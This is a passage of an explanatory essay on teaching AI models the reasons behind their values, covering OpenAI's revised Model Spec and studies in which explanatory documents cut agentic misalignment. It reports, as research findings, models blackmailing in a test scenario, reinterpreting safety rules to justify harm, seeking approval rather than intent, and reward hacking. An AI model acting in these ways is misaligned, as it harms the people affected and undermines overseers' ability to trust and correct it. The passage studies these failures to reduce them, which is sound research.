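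Training data can also be ambiguous about dispositions. Good behaviour under supervision fits both "do what the designers want" and "do what earns approval", and a model might be able to describe which of the two the designers meant without acting on it. Models understand human assumptions better every year, but this only partly supports the optimistic view. Better understanding makes wrong inferences less likely, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model will act on the right ones.

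This distinction arose when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. A model might learn to recite the document without acting on it. In their experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions and did better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had learned more than the text. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, though the answers should be the same.

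### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Explaining the reason for a label can settle cases that the examples leave open. Suppose someone labels red squares A and adds that square parts have to fit into square slots. A learner that understood the explanation would know to label a blue square A without having seen one.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new structure is meant to explain why a model should behave as the document describes.

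The Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. In one example, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old restaurant order in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The Spec says the model should ask the user about this rather than order without comment or silently add a note about the allergy. In another example, the model may compare job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the user correct it.

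In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers that almost any approach would give, so they don't teach what to do in hard cases. Task ambiguity makes this a fair complaint, because an example on which all the candidate values agree doesn't show which of them was meant.

It's too early to tell whether the revision changes how models behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, with results to follow.

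Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested the general idea directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. These statements could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

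The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese data couldn't have caused the difference, because both copies received the same data. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio was 1 and the documents changed the prior. The documents had a smaller effect without the cheese data, so the full effect required both.

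The same method reduced agentic misalignment in two larger Qwen models. The table shows the average percentage of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

The advantage can disappear with enough examples. On Qwen3-32B, examples with written-out reasoning eventually brought misalignment close to zero without the documents, but the test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

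The researchers also compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another divided them into more detailed rules, and the third explained the values behind them. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. More detailed rules are therefore a reasonable alternative to explanations, but they seem easier to reinterpret in this way.

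Kutasov and colleagues found a similar advantage in training Claude. Training on refusals reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, but training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%. They then trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and misbehaviour fell to about 1%.

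That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to match the constitution more closely, and without this step misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. The cheese experiment isolates the effect of reasons better, but it concerns harmless preferences in a small model.

It's also uncertain how well such lessons survive later training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that Li and colleagues did not test their method under reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did test training on constitutional documents under reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the same lesson as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their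 methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.
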